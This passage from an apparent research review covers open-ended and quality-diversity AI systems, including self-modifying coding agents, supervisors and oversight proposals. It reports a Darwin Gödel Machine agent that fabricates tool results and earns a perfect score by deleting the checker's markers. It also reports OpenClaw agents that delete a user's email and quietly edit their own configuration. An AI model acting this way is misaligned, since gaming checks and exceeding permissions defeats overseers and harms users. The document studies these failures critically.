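| True positions | 74.8 | 42.7 |
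| Learned from similarity judgements | 72.5 | 42.0 |
| Best of four methods that use no judgements | 53.0 | 40.0 |

Learning from similarity judgements helped a great deal with the arm but only slightly in the maze. The final archives were also less complete than one would expect from these figures. When the researchers sorted them by true position, the learned method scored 56.4 for the arm and 22.5 for the maze. In the maze, one of the methods without judgements did just as well.

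A third test used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. CLIP scored how well each image matched its prompt, and DreamSim, a model trained on people's similarity judgements, was used to compare images for similarity. The comparison method generated the same number of images and kept those with the highest CLIP scores. Over 100 simple prompts, the two methods had similar CLIP scores (68.5 and 67.6), but the average distance between images was 0.517 for the new method and 0.405 for the other. Part of this gain comes from using DreamSim both to guide the search and to measure the distance.

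A blind study with 50 participants is more convincing. It compared the new method's images with those from a selection rule that ignores variety. Participants found the new method's images more varied in 67 per cent of comparisons, against 25 per cent for the other rule, and preferred them by 58 per cent to 32. When prompts described two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, they also judged its images more accurate, by 53 per cent to 41. This seems to be because variety gave the generator more chances to get the colours right. But the study made no other comparison, so it doesn't show that learned differences work better than a few sensible ones chosen by hand.

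### A language model as judge of quality and kind

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to judge both how good a result is and what kind it is. In one task, the system writes short stories about a spy and a politician. One model generates a new story similar to a few existing ones in its prompt. The system then asks a second model questions such as whether the story is good and whether it is a romance or a horror story, and uses the probabilities of the possible answers to set the story's quality score and its position in the grid.

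The researchers compared their method with four simpler ones on opinion pieces and stories, with five runs of 2,000 steps each. Their method had the highest QD scores, but the model that guided the search also supplied those scores. As a check, the co-authors and some colleagues read samples without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows three of the five methods.

| Method | QD score from human readers | Average quality mark |
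|---|---|---|
| Imitate the same few examples every time | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Search for quality and variety | 0.772 | 3.90 |

The readers rated the full method the same as the simplest one, which does no searching. Searching for quality alone did worse than both, even on quality. A likely cause is overoptimisation. People agreed less with the judge's marks among the texts it scored highest, and the researchers suspect that the search had found phrases that raised the marks without improving the texts.

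In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five forms (such as haiku and limerick) and five tones, and marked them out of ten. It made each new poem by rewriting one from the archive in a different form and tone. After 200 steps, the QD score was 130 out of 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem.

Even so, the search left some cells empty, including limericks. The researchers then told GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for in each rewrite. This worked better, but only with an older version of the model did it beat asking for a new poem of a randomly chosen form and tone each time. If people can name every kind they want, and the model can produce each on request, an archive adds little to the score. An archive is more useful when nobody knows how to produce a certain kind of poem, or when someone wants a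 new poem to keep something of an old one.

### Choosing tasks that are worth learning

A grid has a fixed number of cells, so a search that fills them all has nothing new left to find. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) keeps adding goals instead. It selects what an agent should practise next in a world with far more possible tasks than the agent could learn.

The system first looks for tasks on which the agent is improving. It keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one that responds quickly and one that lags behind. Leaving out an adjustment that gives more weight to hard tasks, learning progress is the gap between them:

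$$LP=\lvert p_{\text{recent}}-p_{\text{gradual}}\rvert$$

If the agent's success rate has risen from about 10 to 30 per cent, the gap is 0.2. The gap is zero for a task that the agent always fails or has completely mastered. A skill that the agent is forgetting also has a gap, so it gets more practice.

Learning progress doesn't distinguish useful skills from trivial ones, so an agent guided by it could spend for ever learning to lay out cutlery in slightly different ways. OMNI therefore uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the practice time for the rest by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all show the same progress, this filter raises the interesting tasks' share of practice from 14 per cent to over 99 per cent.

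Zhang and colleagues used this mixture in Crafter, a simple version of the game Minecraft, and added 1,023 impossible tasks. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks, and in a simulated kitchen, where the language model invents the tasks and writes code to check whether the agent has completed them. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned in a typical run.

| How the system chooses tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, interesting and boring | BabyAI | Kitchen |
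|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress alone | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks in Crafter, presumably because an agent that collects wood well can easily collect five pieces. The language model did almost as well as an ideal filter the researchers built for comparison.

The comparison shows that the filter helps, but it only weakly tests whether the model can judge what is interesting. In Crafter, the boring tasks were repeats of the interesting ones, such as "collect 2 wood", so a model can pass by recognising repetition without being able to judge what makes a new task worthwhile. OMNI still did best in further tests where the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones, but those tasks are also redundant. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on randomly assembled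 tasks, most of which were too hard, so OMNI's advantage there may come mainly from the language model's ability to suggest feasible tasks.

### Writing the world as well as the task

OMNI's kitchen has fixed contents, which limits what an agent can learn there. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environment too. One model reads a few related tasks from an archive, including ones agents failed, and proposes a new one. A second writes a program that creates the scene, the rules and the reward. A separate check compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. An agent then trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on a similar one.

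In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both. The next agent learned to cross that one too. When an agent failed on an obstacle course, the system made one with fewer obstacles. Agents learned 16 tasks in that run and failed 6, and the interest check rejected one proposal.

The researchers compared the full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without the instructions and checks about whether tasks were interesting. They placed descriptions of the generated tasks on a map according to their meaning and counted how many regions each version reached. The full system covered significantly more of the map than either reduced version. However, each version was run only three times, and if two versions were equally good, one or the other would still win all nine pairings of runs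 by chance one time in ten.

In five shorter runs with real training, the full system also produced more tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. A language model decided which tasks were interesting, so this measure favours a system that already used the same kind of judge to filter its tasks. The map is better evidence of variety, but a task can be far from all the others on it and still be pointless.

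The check on whether an agent has succeeded is also imperfect. A language model writes a short program to judge each task, and in a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the program's verdicts 72.7 per cent of the time. The archive may therefore include tasks the agent never really learned, yet the system uses them as a basis for harder ones.

### Is there still a single score?

These methods still use scores, but many instead of one. MAP-Elites needs a quality score in every cell, and the QD score adds these up into one number for the whole archive. OMNI's agents learn from an ordinary reward for each task, and OMNI-EPIC writes a new reward for every environment. These methods score a collection instead of a single result, as a goal such as variety requires.

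These methods do need less from the score, because candidates compete only within their own cell. The editor who could not rank a ghost story against a satire doesn't have to, since the two belong in different cells. She only has to say which of two ghost stories is better, which is often much easier. But she has to compare the two kinds again if the issue has room for only one more piece and the archive contains one of each.

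The grid also keeps stepping stones, like the rambling poem that led to the mock elegy, but only while they are the best of their kind. If another long sad poem scores 4, it will replace the one that scored 3, even if the weaker poem would have led to better poems later. A finer grid keeps more of these candidates but requires more judgements.

Local selection can also reduce the damage from a judge's mistakes. Suppose one poem in a thousand contains a trick that always earns the top mark, and the program writes 2,000 independent poems. If it keeps only the highest scorer, it has about an 86 per cent chance of keeping a poem with the trick. If it spreads the poems evenly over 25 cells and keeps the best of the 80 in each, each cell has about an 8 per cent chance of holding a poem with the trick, so on average about two of the 25 cells do. In MAP-Elites, however, the poems aren't independent.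 A poem with the trick can pass it to its descendants, which can win neighbouring cells and eventually fill the archive.

The choice of traits is a second proxy. A grid sorted by tone and length could be full of good poems that are all about lighthouses, which is mode collapse in a trait that nobody thought to include. Similarly, when Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which a writer would care about. Learned differences may catch such gaps, but only if the people comparing results notice them.

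Interestingness is also a proxy. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of it to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with fresh human feedback. The model also learns what is interesting from what people have already written, so it may reject results that people would learn to value only after seeing them, such as a strange first novel that only the next generation admires. Faldor and colleagues think their system goes beyond its training data because they could not find its environments online, but they can't rule out that it is reproducing similar ones.

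A goal can also become less attractive as the system learns, without a model of human interest. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent choose goals by how much better they will turn out than it expects:

$$U=V-\hat V$$

Here *V* is the total reward the agent would actually collect by pursuing a goal, and $\hat V$ is its current estimate. A goal worth 1 that the agent values at 0.3 has an appeal of 0.7, which falls to zero once the agent has learned the goal's true worth. This keeps the agent moving on to new goals, but the appeal is still a single number at each moment and includes no measure of what people would find worthwhile. Gershman has not yet tested this theory as a working algorithm.

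Of all these systems, Picbreeder relied least on a stored score, because a person chose among the pictures in every generation. A user's taste could change along the way, and a picture of a face could evolve into one of a car without anyone updating a model. But this took a great deal of human attention. The site had almost 90,000 visits, yet most visitors showed little interest in breeding pictures, and Secretan and colleagues concede that the results were not as good as expert artists' work.

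## Keeping agent collectives and self-modifying systems on course

A person judged every generation on Picbreeder. Few people could do that for a group of language-model agents that works for hours, or for a program that rewrites itself for weeks. Designers of such systems instead set rules in advance, use another program to supervise, or test each new version automatically. The main experiments measure success with answer keys, coding tests or scores given by a model, so they provide little direct evidence about taste.

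### Agents that choose their own roles

Developers usually assign each agent in a group a role, such as programmer or tester. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested whether agents do better when they choose their own. The groups worked on invented business tasks, such as planning a change of security system, and the study compared four main ways of coordinating them:

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role, and they then work in parallel.
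- Sequential: agents work in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or stays out.
- Broadcast: agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide after reading one another's announcements.
- Shared: agents all choose at once, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

The table gives the average quality score, which runs from 0.25 to 1.

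| Method | Eight agents using GPT-4.1-mini | Sixteen agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | 0.503 | – |

The sequential method beat the coordinator by 14 per cent in the larger test, and by about 12 per cent with each of two other models. It beat the shared method by 44 per cent in the smaller test. A sequential group is partly self-organising, because the designer sets the order but the division of labour comes from the agents' own choices.

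These results don't show that choosing roles caused the improvement, because agents in the sequential groups could also read finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel. Dochkina credits the sequential method's success to this extra information. In another comparison, which comes closer to isolating the choice of roles, letting agents in groups of eight choose freely instead of fixing their roles raised Claude's score by 3.5 per cent but lowered that of GLM-5, an open model, by 9.6 per cent. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need fixed roles. But GLM-5 was one of the models that did 12 per cent better with the sequential method, so reading earlier work may matter more than choosing a role.

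The quality score comes from another language model, which marks each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use:

$$Q=\frac{s_{\text{accuracy}}+s_{\text{completeness}}+s_{\text{coherence}}+s_{\text{readiness}}}{16}$$

A broader index gives quality a weight of 25 per cent. Relevance to the organisation's mission (which the judge also marks), time and cost get 20 per cent each, and risk gets 15. On this index, the sequential method's lead over the coordinator in the smaller test falls from 13 to about 7 per cent.

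The experiment therefore tests whether a group can do well on criteria that someone has already written down and weighted, not whether it can pursue a goal that is hard to specify this way. Models, not people, marked the answers, and Dochkina warns that model judges may favour wordy ones. The hardest tasks, which involve conflicting interests and have no single correct answer, come closest to questions of taste. On these, groups using GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.61, compared with 0.95 or more on the easier levels. The comparison across three models covers only tasks one level below the hardest.

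### A supervisor that decides when to intervene

An agent can neglect its main task while working on one part of it. For example, a search agent may keep looking up a film after it has found the actress it needed, or an agent that checks answers may keep rejecting good ones. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, call this goal drift and train a separate language model to correct it.

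At each point in a run, the supervisor first takes about 0.3 seconds to judge whether intervening would affect the result. If so, it reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a short note to the agent. In a team, it reads the work that one agent passes to the next and can add a note or send the work back.

To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues stop a run partway and try four different notes. They let the run continue twice after each note, and twice without one. If $\bar R_j$ is the average score after note *j* and *b* the average without a note, the importance of that moment is

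$$q=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left|\bar R_j-b\right|$$

Suppose the run scores 0.4 without a note, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four notes. The moment's importance is 0.2, and the quick judgement learns to rank moments by this number. Training improves the notes by comparing each result with the average of all five, 0.48, so the first two notes become more likely and the other two less likely. A moment when every note lowers the score also counts as important, so the supervisor can learn to intervene there before it has learned to write anything useful.

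Shen and colleagues tested the supervisor on seven sets of factual questions. One test used a single search agent, which received about one note per question. The other used a team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. In that test, the supervisor intervened whenever one agent passed work to another. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
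| No supervisor | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Untrained supervisor | 44.5 | 35.3 |
| Trained supervisor | 49.4 | 47.8 |

The untrained supervisor disrupted the team, which took 24 steps per question instead of 9. Training the supervisor reversed the damage, but the team improved mainly on questions that needed several searches. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team did worse with the trained supervisor than with none.

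The supervisor also used a stronger model than the agents it watched. When it intervened as often as possible with the single agent, the gain rose to 17.1 points. Some of that gain may come from the supervisor doing part of the work, since its notes can include the exact search to run. Having the supervisor answer the questions alone would help show how much of the gain comes from this.

Reference answers defined what counted as being on track during training. The reward was the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, or zero if the agent broke the required format. The supervisor doesn't have a reference answer when it monitors a new run, but what it treats as drift comes from this training.

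A magazine has no reference story to compare new stories with, and rewarding overlap with one would penalise originality. The publisher would have to train the supervisor on a judge's marks, and the supervisor would then learn the judge's mistakes. Drifting from the original task can also be valuable. The Picbreeder user began with an alien's face and ended with a car, a discovery that a supervisor trained to keep him on aliens would have prevented.

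### A goal that no member has

A supervisor that checks each agent's work could still miss where the group as a whole is heading. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a single agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does, including how it responds to changes. Its members don't need to share a plan or even the same aims.

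Their simplest example is a standard design in reinforcement learning, which combines an actor with a critic. Suppose the magazine's headline program has these two parts. The critic predicts how many clicks each headline would get, and its only aim is accuracy. The actor picks the headline with the highest prediction, whatever the real count turns out to be. If *a* is the headline, *q*(*a*) the prediction and *r*(*a*) the actual number of clicks, then

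$$\text{actor: }\max_a\ q(a)\qquad\qquad\text{critic: }\min_q\ \big(q(a)-r(a)\big)^2$$

If headline A would get 100 clicks and B would get 300, an accurate critic predicts those numbers and the actor picks B. If readers' tastes change and A would now get 500, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A. Anyone who assumes that the pair aims for clicks will predict both choices correctly, even though neither part has that aim.

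This works only if the critic also learns about headlines that the actor isn't using. Otherwise the pair can settle on a poor headline because the critic underrates a better one. Engineers also combine these two parts because the combination pursues reward, so the example shows how a group can have a goal that none of its members has, but not how often this happens by accident.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, roughly, a group can't be an agent in any informative sense if every member keeps the same policy no matter how the other members and their surroundings change. The proof assumes that the simplified description of the group keeps all the information its members act on.

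How well a group behaves like one agent also depends on how it makes decisions. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen's satisfaction depended on that country's pollution, *q*, and the world total, *Q*:

$$U=aq-bq^2-dQ^2$$

The values of *a*, *b* and *d* differed between citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues changed some citizens' preferences, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a formula of the same form. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

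| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others | −95% |
| The median vote wins | −89% |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | +9% |

The last rule is partly unpredictable by design, because nobody knows which citizen will decide. Under the other two, changing citizens' preferences had predictable effects on their country, as someone steering it would want. But this was an easy case, because citizens and countries had preferences of the same simple form.

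### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems change their own programs as they run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. The language model stayed the same throughout, but the agent could rewrite the code around it, including its tools and instructions. The name comes from a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version instead:

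1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. This agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful changes included editing more precisely and making several attempts before choosing the best.

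Both self-modification and the archive mattered. Progress was slower when the original agent wrote all the changes, or when the system always built on the latest version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

The best SWE-bench agent also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, so the agents had learned more than the quirks of one test. But the scores used for selection were too high. On the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent, well above its result on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both.

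A later system in *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) solved 72.1 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and 96.7 per cent of Polyglot. It used newer language models, so these figures don't measure its method alone. With the same models, an earlier method scored 3.2 and 5.9 points lower, respectively. In one run of that earlier method, the population had collectively solved 9 more of 60 problems than its best member. Yan and colleagues use such differences by comparing many versions' attempts at the same problem before changing any one version. They still choose the best agent by benchmark score.

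Coding suits self-modification unusually well, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. An agent that got better at writing stories would not get better at editing its own code, so it would need a separate way to improve its programming, as well as a judge for its stories.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent gamed its measure. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a tool and made up the results. To detect this, they had the program attach special markers to the record of every real tool use. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this.

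One agent reached a perfect score of 2 after only two rounds of changes. The checker found nothing because the agent had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The best agent that hadn't used this trick scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favoured the one that cheated. The agents could not see the checking code in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues report that such gaming was more frequent when agents could see it.

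To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues didn't let the agents change how the system selected parents or maintained the archive, but they suggest letting future versions do so. The marker case is a reason for caution, because an agent that couldn't change the scoring rule still got a perfect score by changing the records the rule relied on. A protected area would have to include everything that affects the score.

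In this case, reading the code was enough to identify the cheating. It would be harder to identify cheating at a magazine, because if a reader dislikes a story that the judge scores highly, the program may have fooled the judge, or the reader may have missed what is good about the story.

### Approval that expires

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described a tension between creativity and control in open-ended search in 2020, and Sheth and colleagues have since developed the idea. Because nobody specifies in advance what an open-ended system should find, it can discover things that nobody knew how to ask for, but it is also hard to ensure that those discoveries are valuable or safe.

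Suppose an editor reads 100 stories chosen at random from a program's output and finds them all acceptable. She can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the program's stories are unacceptable, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one bad story in the sample. But if the program later rewrites itself or starts writing in new forms, this conclusion no longer applies, because the sample no longer represents its work.

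Sheth and colleagues express this point in the same notation as open-endedness. Let $M_t$ be what an observer knows at time *t*, $A_{t'}$ an output produced at a later time *t′*, and *L* a measure of how badly an output fits human values. The observer approves an output if its expected misfit is no more than a threshold *ε*. Approval fails to carry over if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad \mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t'})]\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t^*})]>\epsilon$$

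The failure occurs when a system produces one output that passes and a later one that doesn't. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply this failure, because a system could in principle keep surprising people with good work. The formula defines the failure without showing that it must happen, but it explains why approving the first output does not certify the later one.

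It also uses the observer's knowledge at time *t* to assess both outputs, so it leaves out a worse case, in which an observer applies old standards and approves a new kind of output that they would reject if they understood it better.

Sheth and colleagues cite reports of milder versions of this problem in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. One agent had been told to ask before acting. It lost that instruction when the software condensed its memory, and it began deleting its user's email. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but a check at the start would not have revealed how either one later behaved.

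### Reviewing, retraining and restricting

Sheth and colleagues propose several responses, mostly as directions for research. One is for people to keep inspecting outputs as they appear and deciding which ones the system may build on, as Picbreeder's users did. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in about two weeks, so a person could have reviewed all of them at about six a day. Reviewing the output of a program that writes thousands of stories would be much harder. Sheth and colleagues argue that a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety at once. They don't prove this, but human review illustrates the conflict. If the editor can read 20 stories a day, the program must write no more than that or the magazine must print some unread.

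Automatic monitors that need little compute could screen everything and pass doubtful cases to people. Shen and colleagues built a similar supervisor, which uses a quick check to determine when slower reasoning is needed. However, it learned which moments mattered from questions with known answers. A monitor for an open-ended system would have to recognise problems in outputs unlike any it had seen.

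Another response is to retrain the judge as the outputs change. Ding and colleagues did this with their model of similarity, but it measured how results differed rather than how good they were. Sheth and colleagues warn that people's preferences may adapt to what machines produce. A retrained judge might then approve later work because the standard had moved toward the program's output. The magazine could test for this by having its editor re-mark some old stories each year without seeing her earlier marks. If the marks change, her standard has changed too, though that isn't always a fault, since critics sometimes learn to value work they once dismissed.

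Designers can also limit what may change. Sheth and colleagues suggest capping how much each output may differ from the last. But if each step can cover a distance *δ*, then *n* steps can cover *nδ*, so small changes can add up to a large one. Keeping every output within a fixed distance of approved examples would prevent this, but an observer who can tell only a limited number of outputs apart would eventually find nothing new within that range, and the system would no longer be open-ended.

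A third kind of limit protects particular parts of the system. Dochkina proposes that only people control a group's mission and values, that the system may change its standards only with human approval, and that it may adjust its working methods freely. This scheme is untested. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed selection process is a working example of a protected part, but the missing markers show how an agent can get round such protection.

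Open-ended systems might become as easy to direct as single agents, which would be a hopeful answer to all these concerns. Shen and colleagues provide some support, because their training method improved a team by 5.3 points and a single agent by 6.7. But the team's designer had fixed its roles and their order, its members did not learn, and every question had an answer. The voting simulation also provides support for groups whose decisions follow their members' preferences in a regular way. Neither system was open-ended, so neither tests the idea directly. Even if the idea is right, it may not be much comfort, since the OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's email was a single agent.

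A more direct test would run three copies of one story-writing system for several months. The editor would approve the first copy only at the start and review the second every week, while a model regularly retrained on her choices would judge the third. Other editors would compare early and late stories from each copy without knowing when or how they were produced. They would also need to check that the stories were still becoming more varied, because a copy that had stopped changing could pass without being open-ended.
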